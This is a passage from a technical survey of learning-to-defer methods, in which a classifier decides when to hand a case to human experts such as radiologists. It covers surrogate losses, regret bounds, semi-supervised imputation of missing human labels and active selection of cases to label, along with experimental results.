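| CIFAR-100, simulated | 4 → 20 | 18.5% → 21.1% | 18.3% → 18.1% | 19.5% → 22.9% | 19.1% → 18.6% |
| ImageNet, simulated | 4 → 20 | 42.7% → 48.0% | 42.1% → 41.3% | 45.8% → 66.6% | 42.4% → 42.3% |
| MiceBone, human | 2 → 8 | 15.2% → 16.7% | 15.2% → 13.4% | 14.9% → 16.7% | 14.1% → 13.0% |
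| Chaoyang, human | 2 → 8 | 1.3% → 3.4% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 1.5% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 1.0% |

One-vs-all got much worse on ImageNet, even though its ideal class outputs are η_k for any number of experts. Competition within a shared network is therefore a likelier explanation for that result than the shrinking class targets that Liu and colleagues blame for underfitting.

Adding experts can improve accuracy. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. Those experts were models of different sizes, and three may be too few to show the harm that adding experts can cause.

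PiCCE keeps the true answer's term but adds only one expert term, for the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. Choosing the highest-scoring expert first and then checking whether that expert was right would make the loss jump whenever the top expert changed. With cross-entropy, the target for class k becomes η_k/(1+V), where V is the probability that at least one expert is right, so the target is never less than half of η_k.

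Consistency then also requires that adding the best expert to any group of the others raise the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding any rival would. This condition can fail, although Liu and colleagues call it mild. Suppose one radiologist is right on 50% of images like x, and two specialists are each right on 45%, never on the same images. Every image the first radiologist reads correctly is also read correctly by one of the specialists, half by each. The PiCCE loss with cross-entropy is then lowest when the outputs for the specialists cover all their correct readings and the output for the first radiologist is zero. If no diagnosis has a probability above 45%, the system defers to a specialist, and more data cannot remove the resulting regret of 0.05.

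*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* (Montreuil et al.) describes how starvation arises during training. On each case, PiCCE lowers the score of every correct expert except the highest-scoring one, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, a system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases where several experts were right, while one trained with the paper's proposed loss chose the specialist on such cases with probability 0.994.

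### The decoupled loss

That loss gives the K answers their own softmax and each expert a separate logistic output u_j:

L_dec = −log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [1{m_j = y}·log u_j + 1{m_j ≠ y}·log(1 − u_j)].

The ideal outputs are the η_k and a_j themselves. For one expert and λ = 1, the loss is the hybrid one that Narasimhan and colleagues used for their threshold method. Montreuil and colleagues extend it to J experts and average the expert terms, so that duplicating an expert doesn't increase the experts' total weight.

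They proved that

deferral regret ≤ max(√2, √(2J/λ)) · √(surrogate regret).

The √2 term comes from mistaking one answer for another, and the second term comes from mistakes involving an expert. Pinsker's inequality is tighter for a yes-or-no output than in its general form, and using the tighter version for the mistakes involving an expert reduces the second term to √(J/λ).

The paper's main test used a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The next table gives accuracies averaged over four runs. "Classifier" is the accuracy of the system's own answers on all test images, without deferral.

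| Loss | Team, 8 experts | Team, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Classifier trained without experts | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
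| Mean absolute error | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

With 32 experts, the classifier trained by cross-entropy was right on 87.2% of images but the team was right on only 71.2%, so most of the loss came from needless deferral rather than an underfitted classifier. The asymmetric softmax, however, damaged its classifier. Its estimate for every expert depends on the scores of the answers, so errors in those estimates affect the gradients for the answers and can add up when there are many experts. Mean absolute error has a linear calibration function and the strongest guarantee on realizable data, but the classifier trained with it here performed at chance.

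The losses differed much less with real human labels. On CIFAR-10H, Montreuil and colleagues froze a pretrained network, trained only linear outputs, and drew 5, 10 or 20 human responses per image. The decoupled loss reached 96.2% accuracy in all three cases, while cross-entropy reached 95.5% to 95.6%, PiCCE 95.6% to 95.7%, one-vs-all 95.5% to 96.0% and the asymmetric softmax 95.3% to 96.0%. The classifier alone was right on about 89% of images. Cross-entropy got no worse with more responses, perhaps because the network was frozen and the experts' terms in the loss could not change its features. The people who responded also varied from image to image, so the system had little chance to learn one person's strengths.

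On Covertype, a dataset about forest types, the experts were five pretrained models. The decoupled system was right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the system's own classifier reached 94.1%, so deferral reduced the system's accuracy.

A test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, helps separate the causes of cross-entropy's weaker performance. Montreuil and colleagues duplicated a panel of eight specialists to make panels of 16 and 32, which added no information. The decoupled loss beat cross-entropy in all 36 matched comparisons. It still led by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points when the answers and the experts had entirely separate networks. Competition for shared features therefore cannot fully explain the gap, and the shared softmax must contribute.

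### How the bounds grow with the number of experts

Most regret bounds for these losses have the form deferral regret ≤ A·√(surrogate regret). If surrogate regret falls like 1/√n, the number of cases needed grows like A⁴. The last column of the table applies this to an increase from one expert to nine, with everything else held fixed.

| Loss and source of the bound | A | One expert | Nine experts | Increase in cases |
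|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, *Principled Approaches* | √2·(J+1) | 2.8 | 14.1 | 625 times |
| Cross-entropy, as Montreuil and colleagues give it | √(2(J+1)) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 25 times |
| Cross-entropy, by the chain rule | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | none |
| Decoupled, λ = 1 | √(2J) | 1.4 | 4.2 | 81 times |
| Decoupled, λ = J | √2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | none |

The chain-rule argument involves only the best action and the chosen one, so it gives ψ(t) = t²/4 for any number of experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for a router that chooses among fixed experts. If no expert's cost exceeds C₀, the coefficient is 2√C₀, with no factor for the number of experts. The growth in the first two rows is therefore an artefact of the proofs.

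The statistical error grows with the number of experts, because each extra expert adds a score function and another log-loss term. Repeating the earlier count of Rademacher complexities gives (K+J)(J+2)·R_n, and the largest possible loss becomes (J+1)·(2C + log(K+J)). For the pneumonia system, the constant c in c/√n rises from about 35 with one expert to about 360 with nine, so the bound requires roughly 100 times as many cases even with A fixed at 2.

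The choice of λ doesn't prevent this growth for the decoupled loss. Setting λ = J keeps A at √2, but the largest possible loss grows in proportion to J. Setting λ = 1 keeps the loss small, but A² grows in proportion to J. Either way, the general bound requires on the order of J²/ε⁴ cases.

For a hospital that already has its models and trains only a router, *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that avoids the square-root conversion. It limits the router's error to a margin-based training error plus 4√(2J) times a Rademacher complexity that weights each expert separately, where J is the number of experts. At a fixed complexity, going from two experts to eight doubles this second term, so keeping it constant takes four times as many cases. When one expert is best on most inputs, a trained router tends to send it nearly everything, and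 the cases that would show a specialist's value are rare in the training data. The separate weights address this problem.

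## Learning from few human decisions

In the bounds so far, every case has both a true answer and a human label. Hospitals usually have many more true answers than human labels, because a true answer can come from a radiology report or a laboratory test, while a human label takes a particular radiologist's time. CheXpert, the X-ray collection on which Mozannar and Sontag tested their simulated radiologists, has over 224,000 images with answers taken automatically from radiology reports. Panels of radiologists separately read the images of only 700 patients.

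Let n_l be the number of cases with both a true answer and a human label, and n_u the number with only a true answer. We assume for now that the hospital randomly picks which cases a human labels.

### Joint and staged training

Charusaie and colleagues describe joint training as fitting the classifier and the rejector together on only the n_l complete cases. Staged training first fits the classifier on the n_u other cases, then fits the rejector on the n_l complete ones.

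Their Proposition 1 compares the two for problems with two possible answers, assuming that H contains the best possible classifier, the one that picks the most probable answer for every x. In the notation of the benchmark bound, with probability at least 1−δ, the staged pair (ĥ, r̂) satisfies

L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h*, r*) + R_{n_u}(H) + R_{n_l}(G) + human-error term + confidence term.

The bound for joint training has R_{n_l}(H) in place of R_{n_u}(H). The human-error term depends on n_l in both bounds. The confidence term for staged training depends on the smaller of n_l and n_u.

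The assumption about H matters because the rejector will later keep only some of the cases. The best possible classifier is best on every subset of cases, so the excess error of ĥ on the kept cases is at most its excess error on all cases. Without the assumption, a classifier could be close to the best overall but far from the best on the cases the rejector keeps.

Suppose the classifier and rejector classes have VC dimensions d_H = 100 and d_R = 10, and the hospital has 1,000 cases with human labels and 100,000 without. The VC formula bounds the classifier's term by 0.81 for joint training and 0.13 for staged training. Joint training would need 100,000 human labels to match the 0.13. The bound on the rejector's term is 0.33 either way, and adding cases without human labels doesn't reduce it.

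Reducing the rejector's term to 0.1 takes about 16,900 human labels. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) cite an average of 50 cases a day for a radiologist, so one radiologist would need about 338 days to provide these labels.

Once the classifier is fixed, the choice between classifier and human matters only on cases where exactly one of them is right. If the classifier errs on 10% of cases and the radiologist on 5%, these are at most 15% of cases. Counting only these cases, as in the corrected human-error term, replaces the rejector's term and the human-error term with a single term of about 0.105 for 1,000 human labels. Reaching 0.1 then takes far fewer labels, about 1,160, or 23 days.

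The number of human labels needed still grows like 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, with either kind of training. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, since distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 6% one took about 1,300 human labels even for a single group of images.

The two sets of cases used in staged training must also be separate. Otherwise a large network could memorise the answers, so the rejector would not learn to defer, much as happened with the Madras loss on CIFAR-10.

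### What staging can cost

If H does not contain the best possible classifier, staging can produce a worse system even with unlimited data, as in Mozannar and Sontag's population with two groups.

In Theorem 1, Charusaie and colleagues try to measure this harm with unlimited data. For a given pair of classes, they consider the largest gap between the staged team's error and the best team's error over all populations and humans. The theorem puts the smallest such gap, among all pairs with VC dimensions d_H and d_R, between 1/(d_H + 1) and d_R/d_H.

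A small example shows where the lower bound comes from. The classifier and the rejector each use a threshold on one image measurement, and either answer is allowed on either side of the threshold, so both VC dimensions are 2. The population has three groups.

| Measurement | Share of images | True answer | Radiologist | Staged classifier | Best team's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Healthy | Right | Right | Wrong |
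| 2 | 34% | Pneumonia | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | 32% | Healthy | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A threshold can classify any two of the three groups correctly, but not all three. The staged classifier therefore misclassifies the smallest group. The radiologist is also wrong on that group, so the team errs on 32% of images whatever the rejector does. The best team's classifier misclassifies the first group instead, and the team makes no errors because it defers that group to the radiologist. As the three groups' shares become equal, the gap between the two teams' error rates approaches 1/3, which is 1/(d_H + 1).

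The general construction has d_H + 1 groups of nearly equal size, and no classifier in H can answer correctly on all of them. The human errs only on the smallest group. The rejector must be able to separate two of the groups, so the proof assumes that d_R is at least 2. It also assumes that H can fit any d_H of the groups. Linear rules can do this when the groups are in general position, but some classes cannot.

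Suppose a class of classifiers may answer freely on d_H particular images but must answer "healthy" on all others. Its VC dimension is d_H, but the answer on one image never restricts the answer on another. The staged classifier is therefore the best in its class on every subset of cases, and staging creates no gap. Since the theorem takes the smallest gap over all classes, this class makes that minimum zero, and the stated lower bound is false. The paper's construction still proves a gap of 1/(d_H + 1) for linear rules.

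For the upper bound, Charusaie and colleagues chose a convenient pair of classes. The classifier may answer 1 on at most d_H points, and the rejector may defer at most d_R points. The best team defers d_R points, which lets the classifier answer 1 on up to d_R others. Staging loses at most the value of the d_R least valuable of the d_H points, which is at most d_R/d_H of their total value.

Other pairs of classes can do much worse. Suppose the classifier in the example uses 99 measurements, so that d_H is 100, but 98 of them are the same for every patient. If the rejector still uses one measurement, d_R/d_H is 0.02, but the gap is still 0.32. Staging is safe when the classifier class comes close to the best possible classifier on the population at hand, which a high VC dimension does not guarantee.

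On CIFAR-10, with one of Mozannar and Sontag's simulated experts, Charusaie and colleagues found that the advantage of joint training over staged training shrank as they enlarged the classifier. When most images had no human label, staged training was more accurate. Joint training improved if the network first learned to classify the images that had no human label, but it was still less accurate than staged training when human labels were few.

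### Joint training on all the cases

Charusaie and colleagues say that joint training can use only the n_l complete cases, but the deferral loss does not require this. The classifier's mistakes on kept cases can be counted without any human labels, and only the human's mistakes on deferred cases need them. With N = n_l + n_u, one can minimise

(1/N) Σ 1{h(x_i) ≠ y_i} · 1{r(x_i) = 0} + (1/n_l) Σ 1{m_i ≠ y_i} · 1{r(x_i) = 1},

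where the first sum runs over all N cases and the second over the n_l cases with human labels. For any fixed classifier and rejector, the expected value of this expression is the team's true error rate.

In the example with 1,000 human labels and a 5% human error rate, the complexity terms are 0.125 for the classifier, 0.045 for the rejector in the first sum and 0.051 for the rejector in the second. They add up to 0.22 for this method, compared with 0.23 for staged training with the tighter rejector term. This method also has no staging gap and does not need the best possible classifier to be in H, but the exact search is as hard as before.

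L_CE splits in the same way, with −log p_y averaged over all cases and −1{m = y}·log p_⊥ over the human-labelled ones. This is risky for a large network because the only term on a case without a human label is −log p_y, which pushes p_⊥ towards zero. A network that can recognise individual images could defer on the 1,000 labelled images where the human was right and classify everything else itself.

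The decoupled loss of Montreuil and colleagues doesn't have this pull, because it uses a separate logistic output for the human's accuracy. Cases without a human label don't change that output's loss.

### Filling in the missing labels

Imputation fills in the missing human labels with predictions. Mozannar and Sontag first train a model on the n_l cases to predict whether the human errs. They use its predictions to label the other n_u cases, then train with L_CE on all the cases. The first model doesn't need to predict the human's answer, since L_CE depends only on whether the human was right.

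Their 2020 experiment used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowdworker labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. They used half of the images, with their human labels, for training and the other half as the test set. The 50,000 ordinary training images had true answers but no crowdworker labels. The table gives averages over ten random splits, and its last column can be calculated from the other three.

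| Method | Team accuracy | Share kept by the classifier | Classifier on kept images | Human on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, then L_CE | 96.29% | 51.7% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| L_CE on images without human labels, then fine-tuning | 96.03% | 60.8% | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| Separate confidence models | 95.09% | 79.5% | 96.1% | 91.2% |

The simulated annotator alone was right on 95.22% of images. Imputation added about one point to that accuracy, while separate confidence models added nothing. The gap of 0.26 points between the first two methods is about one standard deviation across splits. With 5,000 labels and an error rate just under 5%, the imputation model had only about 240 human mistakes to learn from.

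The experiment is dated because classifiers now make few errors on CIFAR-10. Researchers who still use it to study deferral often weaken the classifier on purpose so that some images are worth deferring to the human.

### How wrong guesses enter the guarantee

Let ã(x) be the human's accuracy according to the training labels, real and imputed together. A system trained on these labels learns to compare the class probabilities with ã(x) instead of a(x). Its deferral regret satisfies

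deferral regret ≤ 2·√(surrogate regret on the imputed data) + average of |ã(x) − a(x)|.

The first term is the usual conversion for L_CE, applied as if the imputed labels were real. The second term comes from replacing a with ã, which changes a rule's apparent error only on the cases it defers. When we compare the learned rule with the ideal one, these changes cancel wherever both rules defer or both keep the case. The remaining difference is at most the average of |ã − a|.

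More cases without human labels can shrink the first term but not the second, which depends on how well n_l human labels determine a(x). Suppose the images fall into 100 equally common groups and the human is right 95% of the time in each. With 5,000 labels, or about 50 per group, the average error in the estimated accuracy is about 0.025. That is 2.5 percentage points, more than the one-point gain in the CIFAR-10H experiment. However, the bound is a worst case, and errors in estimating a(x) cause regret only where they change a decision.

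Yes-or-no guesses make the second term larger than it needs to be. If the radiologist is right about some kind of image 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the more likely outcome guesses "right" every time, so the radiologist's accuracy in the imputed labels is 100%. With ten imputed labels for every real one, as in the CIFAR-10H experiment, ã is 0.97. The system should leave these images to a classifier that is right on 80% of them, but it defers them all, which gives a regret of 0.1.

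The effect may explain why the imputation method deferred almost half the images. On an easy image, the method makes the human seem almost always correct, which makes the ideal outputs for deferral and for the true answer almost equal. Small errors in the network then determine which output is larger.

A simple remedy is to keep the estimated probability â(x) and train on −log p_y − â(x)·log p_⊥ for the cases without a human label. L_CE is linear in the indicator 1{m = y}, so replacing the indicator with an unbiased estimate of the human's accuracy leaves the average loss unchanged.

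Charusaie and colleagues prove a guarantee with yes-or-no guesses, as part of a method that also chooses which cases to label. They assume that some function of x predicts every human mistake exactly. Then a(x) is always 0 or 1, and guesses that are wrong on a share ε of cases add at most ε to the regret. The assumption does not hold for a radiologist who is right 90% of the time on images that look alike.

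### Semi-supervised methods

Basic imputation learns about the human only from the n_l labelled images. In 2023, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues added semi-supervised learning, which also uses the unlabelled images. In FixMatch, a common version, the model predicts a label for a slightly altered image. If it is at least 95% confident, it treats the prediction as correct and learns to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy. Hemmer's method models one human at a time, so a hospital with ten radiologists would have to train ten models.

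*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) replaces the separate models with a single one. This model takes a small set of an expert's past decisions, together with the true answers, and predicts whether that expert will be right on a new image. FixMatch extends its training to images the expert never saw. The predictions then supply labels for the whole dataset, and a deferral system trains on those labels with a version of L_CE.

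The tests used ten simulated experts, each always right on some classes and always wrong on the rest. The table compares a rejector that adapts to each expert with one that treats all experts the same. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Human labels per expert | Classifier alone | Expert alone | Team, one rejector for all | Team, adapted to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
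| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3% | 82.0% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| GTSRB | 86 | 74.8% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% |

A hundred labels is very few, but these experts are unusually easy to learn. Each one is always right or always wrong within a class, so a single decision shows whether the expert is right on that whole class. If the system knew that the experts behaved this way, ten labels would be enough for CIFAR-10 and 43 for GTSRB. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a clean initial set, and that inconsistent errors in it can do disproportionate damage.

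Real radiologists are inconsistent in this sense. If one is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, a well-calibrated model never reaches 95% confidence when predicting whether that radiologist is right, so FixMatch gains nothing from the unlabelled images. The classifier was also deliberately small, which left more room for improvement. When the simulated experts knew only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the adapted system was 0.9 to 3.6 points less accurate than the classifier alone.

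Nguyen and colleagues treat each missing human label as an unknown quantity and estimate its probabilities instead of making a yes-or-no guess. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. One step computes probabilities for the missing labels and for which reader should take each case. The other uses those probabilities to retrain the models of the readers and the rule that assigns cases.

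The inferred labels depend partly on the current assignment rule. Under the model, the true answer comes from whichever reader takes the case. A reader's missing label is therefore shifted towards the true answer in proportion to how strongly the system already favours that reader, which means an early preference could reinforce itself.

The experiments removed 30%, 50% or 70% of each expert's labels, a much milder shortage. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so removing 70% still leaves about 15,000 labels per expert. The medical datasets had real human labels, including labels from eight experts on MiceBone who were each right about 80% to 85% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy over a range of workloads instead of a single figure, and say their method matches or outperforms earlier ones, including Hemmer's.

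### A radiologist the system has never seen

A system trained on a hospital's current radiologists has no labels from one who joins later. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train the rejector on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a short record of that expert's past decisions. The new radiologist might read a few dozen old images before the first shift. The system turns this record into a list of numbers that the rejector receives along with each image. One version gives more weight to past images that resemble the current one.

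A synthetic example shows the benefit of adapting to each expert. In one cluster of cases the two answers are equally likely, so the classifier is right half the time. Three experts are right on these cases 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, for an average of 59%. An ideal rejector for the average expert would send the whole cluster to whoever is available. If that were the worst expert, the error rate there would rise from 50% to 99%. With records of 60 decisions, the adaptive system never deferred to the worst expert and sent the entire cluster to the best one.

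In the image experiments, the records contained 50 decisions for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. Half of the simulated experts in the evaluation were new to the system. Adaptation raised team accuracy more when the experts differed more from one another. Without any record, the system handled nearly 99% of cases itself, which is sensible when it has no information about the expert.

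Fifty decisions across ten classes is about five per class. An expert who is right 90% of the time in a class gets all five right 59% of the time, so five decisions can show large differences in skill but not small ones. The rest of the system's information has to come from the experts it trained on. Ramgolam and colleagues object that this training still takes a very large number of human labels, which their own method tries to reduce.

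### Collecting labels during use

A hospital can also start with few human labels and gather more as the system runs, since every deferred case produces one. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a version of this for numerical predictions. The system learns the true outcome of every case, so it can keep measuring its model's error even on cases it sends to an expert, but it gets an expert's answer only if it pays for it. This is a sequential version of the split between n_u and n_l.

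Under the more limited feedback in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, total regret over T cases grows at most on the order of T^(2/3), so on the order of 1/ε³ cases are enough to bring average regret down to ε. When near-ties are rare, the bound improves to √T, and on the order of 1/ε² cases are enough.

The rejector selects which cases the human sees, so labels gathered this way are not a random sample. If it wrongly assigns the classifier a group of images that the radiologist reads better, the system gets no human labels from that group with which to correct the mistake.

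## Choosing which cases to show the human

The counts of human labels so far assume that a hospital chooses the cases to label at random. If it has many diagnosed images but only a few hours of a radiologist's time, it could instead pick the images whose readings would be most informative. Researchers call this active learning. It can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the largest reductions require a human whose mistakes are completely predictable.

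### Querying where the remaining rules disagree

Suppose a radiologist misreads an image exactly when some measurement of it exceeds an unknown threshold, and the measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the radiologist was right at 0.2 and wrong at 0.7, the threshold lies between those values. Showing the radiologist an image at 0.1 would add nothing, because 0.1 is below every threshold still possible. An image at 0.5 would rule out part of the remaining range.

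The CAL algorithm, which Cohn and colleagues introduced in 1994, extends this idea to any class of yes-or-no rules. It keeps the version space, the set of all rules in the class that fit the labels so far. The disagreement region contains the cases on which at least two of those rules differ. CAL requests labels only for random cases from that region, drops every rule that gets one wrong, and repeats with the smaller region.

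The table gives the number of readings that is enough, with 95% probability, for every remaining threshold to have an error of at most ε.

| Error ε | Random images | Random images from the disagreement region | Image in the middle of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 368 | 140 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 3,688 | 210 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 36,900 | 308 | 14 |

The third column assumes batches of 20 to 22 readings. A batch that size very probably narrows the gap on each side of the threshold to a quarter of the region's width or less, which at least halves the region.

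How well this works for other classes depends on the disagreement coefficient. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a measure of how many cases have uncertain labels within a set of plausible rules. Write B(r) for the rules that differ from the true one on at most a share r of cases, and DIS(B(r)) for the cases on which some of those rules disagree. The coefficient is

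θ = max over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(r))) / r.

Thresholds within r of the true one disagree on an interval of width at most 2r, so θ is 2 in the example.

In the general case, each round of labeling also halves the disagreement region. Suppose the region contains a share Δ of all cases. If the number of random labels from the region is of order θ times the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors, every surviving rule errs on at most a share 1/(2θ) of the region. Its error over all cases is then at most Δ/(2θ). By the definition of θ, rules with error this small disagree on at most θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2 of all cases. About log₂(1/ε) rounds therefore shrink the region to a share ε of all cases.

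If θ is large, the savings can disappear. Suppose the images fall into 100 equally common groups, and the hospital knows that the radiologist errs either on every image in one group or on none. In fact, the radiologist never errs. Each rule of the form "wrong on this group only" differs from the truth on 1% of images, and together these rules disagree on every image, so θ is 100. The hospital needs a reading from every group, which takes 100 readings if it chooses the images and about 519 on average if it samples at random, so choosing saves a factor of about 5. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), which studies learning from several populations at once, notes that a large coefficient can make an active method need more labels than random sampling.

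### When disagreement about deferral never ends

Charusaie and colleagues applied CAL to deferral. They assume that some classifier and rejector in the model class make no errors as a team, and that true answers are available for as many cases as needed. They aim to request as few human labels as possible.

The simpler method starts with every classifier-rejector pair whose classifier is right on all the cases its rejector keeps. Checking this takes only the true answers. The results of two such pairs can differ only on cases that one defers and the other keeps, so the method collects human labels for those cases. It then drops every pair that defers a case the human got wrong.

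This can go on forever. Suppose half the images are healthy and half show pneumonia. One available classifier reads both kinds correctly and the other calls everything healthy. One rejector never defers and the other defers the pneumonia images, which the radiologist always reads correctly. Three of the four pairs make no errors. Their rejectors disagree on the pneumonia images, so the method requests a reading of one, finds that the radiologist was right, and drops nothing. Every later round is the same. The hospital could safely use any of the three pairs, but the method has no way to recognise this. (As printed, the example has a human who always answers 0. That must be a slip, because such a human would be wrong on the second kind of image and a single reading would end the disagreement.)

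Charusaie and colleagues prove that the method works if exactly one pair makes no errors. Having only one such pair is unlikely in practice, because many images are easy enough for either the program or the radiologist to classify correctly.

### The Disagreement on Disagreements algorithm

To avoid the problem, Charusaie and colleagues add the assumption already met under imputation: some function of x, here from a known class D, predicts every human mistake. Their algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, then has two stages:

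1. Run CAL on D. In each round, draw images from the disagreement region, record whether the human was right, and drop every function that predicted wrongly.
2. Collect further cases with true answers only, and use a surviving function to fill in whether the human would have erred. Choose a classifier and rejector that make no errors on these cases.

The final pair need not be unique, because the first stage looks for the human's mistakes and not for the best rejector.

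Let d_D be the VC dimension of D and θ its disagreement coefficient. With probability at least 1−δ, the team's error is at most ε after a number of human labels of order

d_D · θ · log((θ/δ) · log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε).

The theorem also requires a number of true answers of order

(max(d_H, d_R) · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The proof adds up two sources of error. CAL reduces the share of wrong predictions about the human to ε/4, which adds at most ε/4 to the team's error. The rest comes from choosing a classifier and rejector on a finite sample, and the general 1/√n theorem bounds it.

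For d_D = 10, θ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the formula for human labels on chosen cases gives about 1,400 labels at ε = 0.01 and 2,300 at ε = 0.001, leaving out constant factors. Charusaie and colleagues compare their result with the order log(1/ε)/ε² for random labels, but acknowledge that their own result assumes an error-free team. Under the same assumptions, random labels follow the faster noise-free rate, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) quotes as (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For d = 10, this rate gives about 4,900 labels at ε = 0.01 and 72,000 at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.1 it gives 260, fewer than the 630 for chosen cases, so choosing cases reduces labeling mainly when the hospital needs high accuracy.

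The number of true answers can also be reduced. The second stage looks for a classifier, a rejector and an error function that together fit every case, and the assumptions guarantee that such a combination exists. The noise-free result therefore applies to the combination, so order 1/ε true answers are enough, up to logarithms. If all three classes have VC dimension 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 14,000 true answers, compared with 490,000 from the published formula, again ignoring constants.

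One drawback is that the first stage ignores the classifier. If the classifier already reads 80% of images perfectly, the radiologist's mistakes on those images don't matter to the team, but the algorithm still uses human labels to find them.

The only experiment with the algorithm is a simulation with one measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above 0.3, the true answer is always 1 and the human is always wrong. Below 0.3, the true answer is a coin toss and the human is always right. The ideal team defers every case below 0.3 to the human and makes no errors. The classifiers and rejectors came from 100 random threshold rules, and Charusaie and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 generated training sets. The algorithm needed fewer human labels than joint or staged training to reach a similar error. This setup is close to the best possible case for the algorithm, because a single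 threshold describes all of the human's mistakes.

### What an inconsistent human does to the guarantee

A radiologist who is right on 90% of images that look alike violates both assumptions, and CAL then fails quickly. The best function for this radiologist predicts no mistakes, but CAL discards it at the radiologist's first mistake. The chance that CAL still has it after 20 readings is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

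A more tolerant method could keep every function whose error is close to the lowest, and Charusaie and colleagues believe that their results can extend to this setting. But as in imputation, yes-or-no predictions still wouldn't show how reliable the radiologist is. Random variation also limits how many human labels a careful choice of images can save. Telling a 4% error rate from a 6% one took about 1,300 human labels for a group of identical-looking images, and within such a group it makes no difference which images the radiologist reads. In the worst case, the number of human labels needed is therefore again of order 1/ε².

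### Budgeted deferral with several experts

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates inconsistent experts. The hospital trains its classifier first and then treats it as one of J fixed experts. It then trains a router, which scores each expert and sends the case to the highest-scoring one. This method requests at most one expert's answer per training case, whereas the standard method needs every expert's answer on every case.

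Let ℓ(r, x, k) be the loss of router r on case x when expert k is the target, for instance log-loss. The surrogate loss adds up ℓ(r, x, k) over the experts who were right, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each new case with a known true answer, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Pick an expert k at random, each with probability 1/J.
2. Let p be the largest difference in ℓ(r, x, k) between any two routers still under consideration.
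3. With probability p, request the expert's answer and store the case with weight J/p. Otherwise, request nothing.
4. Drop every router whose weighted average loss exceeds the lowest by more than a slack Δ_t.

Steps 2 to 4 adapt an earlier algorithm, importance-weighted active learning. The weights correct for the cases without an answer, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the surrogate loss. For example, with two experts and p = 0.2, the method requests a given expert's answer on one in ten cases and gives each answer a weight of ten. The slack keeps one surprising answer from eliminating a good router.

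The slack starts out large. For a finite set of N routers, after t cases,

Δ_t = (J+1) · √(8·log(2t(t+1)N²/δ)/t).

With two experts, 2,048 routers and δ = 0.05, it is still 0.52 after 10,000 cases, on a loss that never exceeds 1. It falls to 0.1 after about 320,000 cases.

### The two theorems

By the accuracy theorem, the learned router's average surrogate loss after T cases exceeds the lowest in its class by at most 2Δ_{T−1}, with probability at least 1−δ. This bound is of order J/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

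The query theorem bounds the expected number of requested answers by

4θK · (S*·T + O((J+1)·√(T·log(NT/δ)))).

Here S* is the lowest average surrogate loss of any router in the class, and θ is a disagreement coefficient for losses instead of yes-or-no answers. The factor K, called the slope asymmetry, measures how strongly the difference between two routers' losses can depend on which experts were right. If S* is zero, the number of queries grows like √T, which DeSalvo and colleagues improve to log T in an appendix.

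Both theorems concern the surrogate loss. Turning the first into a limit on deferral regret requires the square-root conversion and a class that contains the ideal router. Limiting deferral regret to ε this way requires a surrogate regret of order ε².

| Quantity | Order in J and ε | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a true answer, T | J²/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Queries from the √T part | J²/ε² | 4 times as many |
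| Queries from the S* part | S*·J²/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |

For two experts, 4,096 routers, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, T is about 2.9 billion, even before accounting for the rescaling of the loss. The √T part grows no faster with 1/ε than the number of human labels in the benchmark, which draws its cases at random. The S* part grows faster than the benchmark unless S* is of order ε² or smaller.

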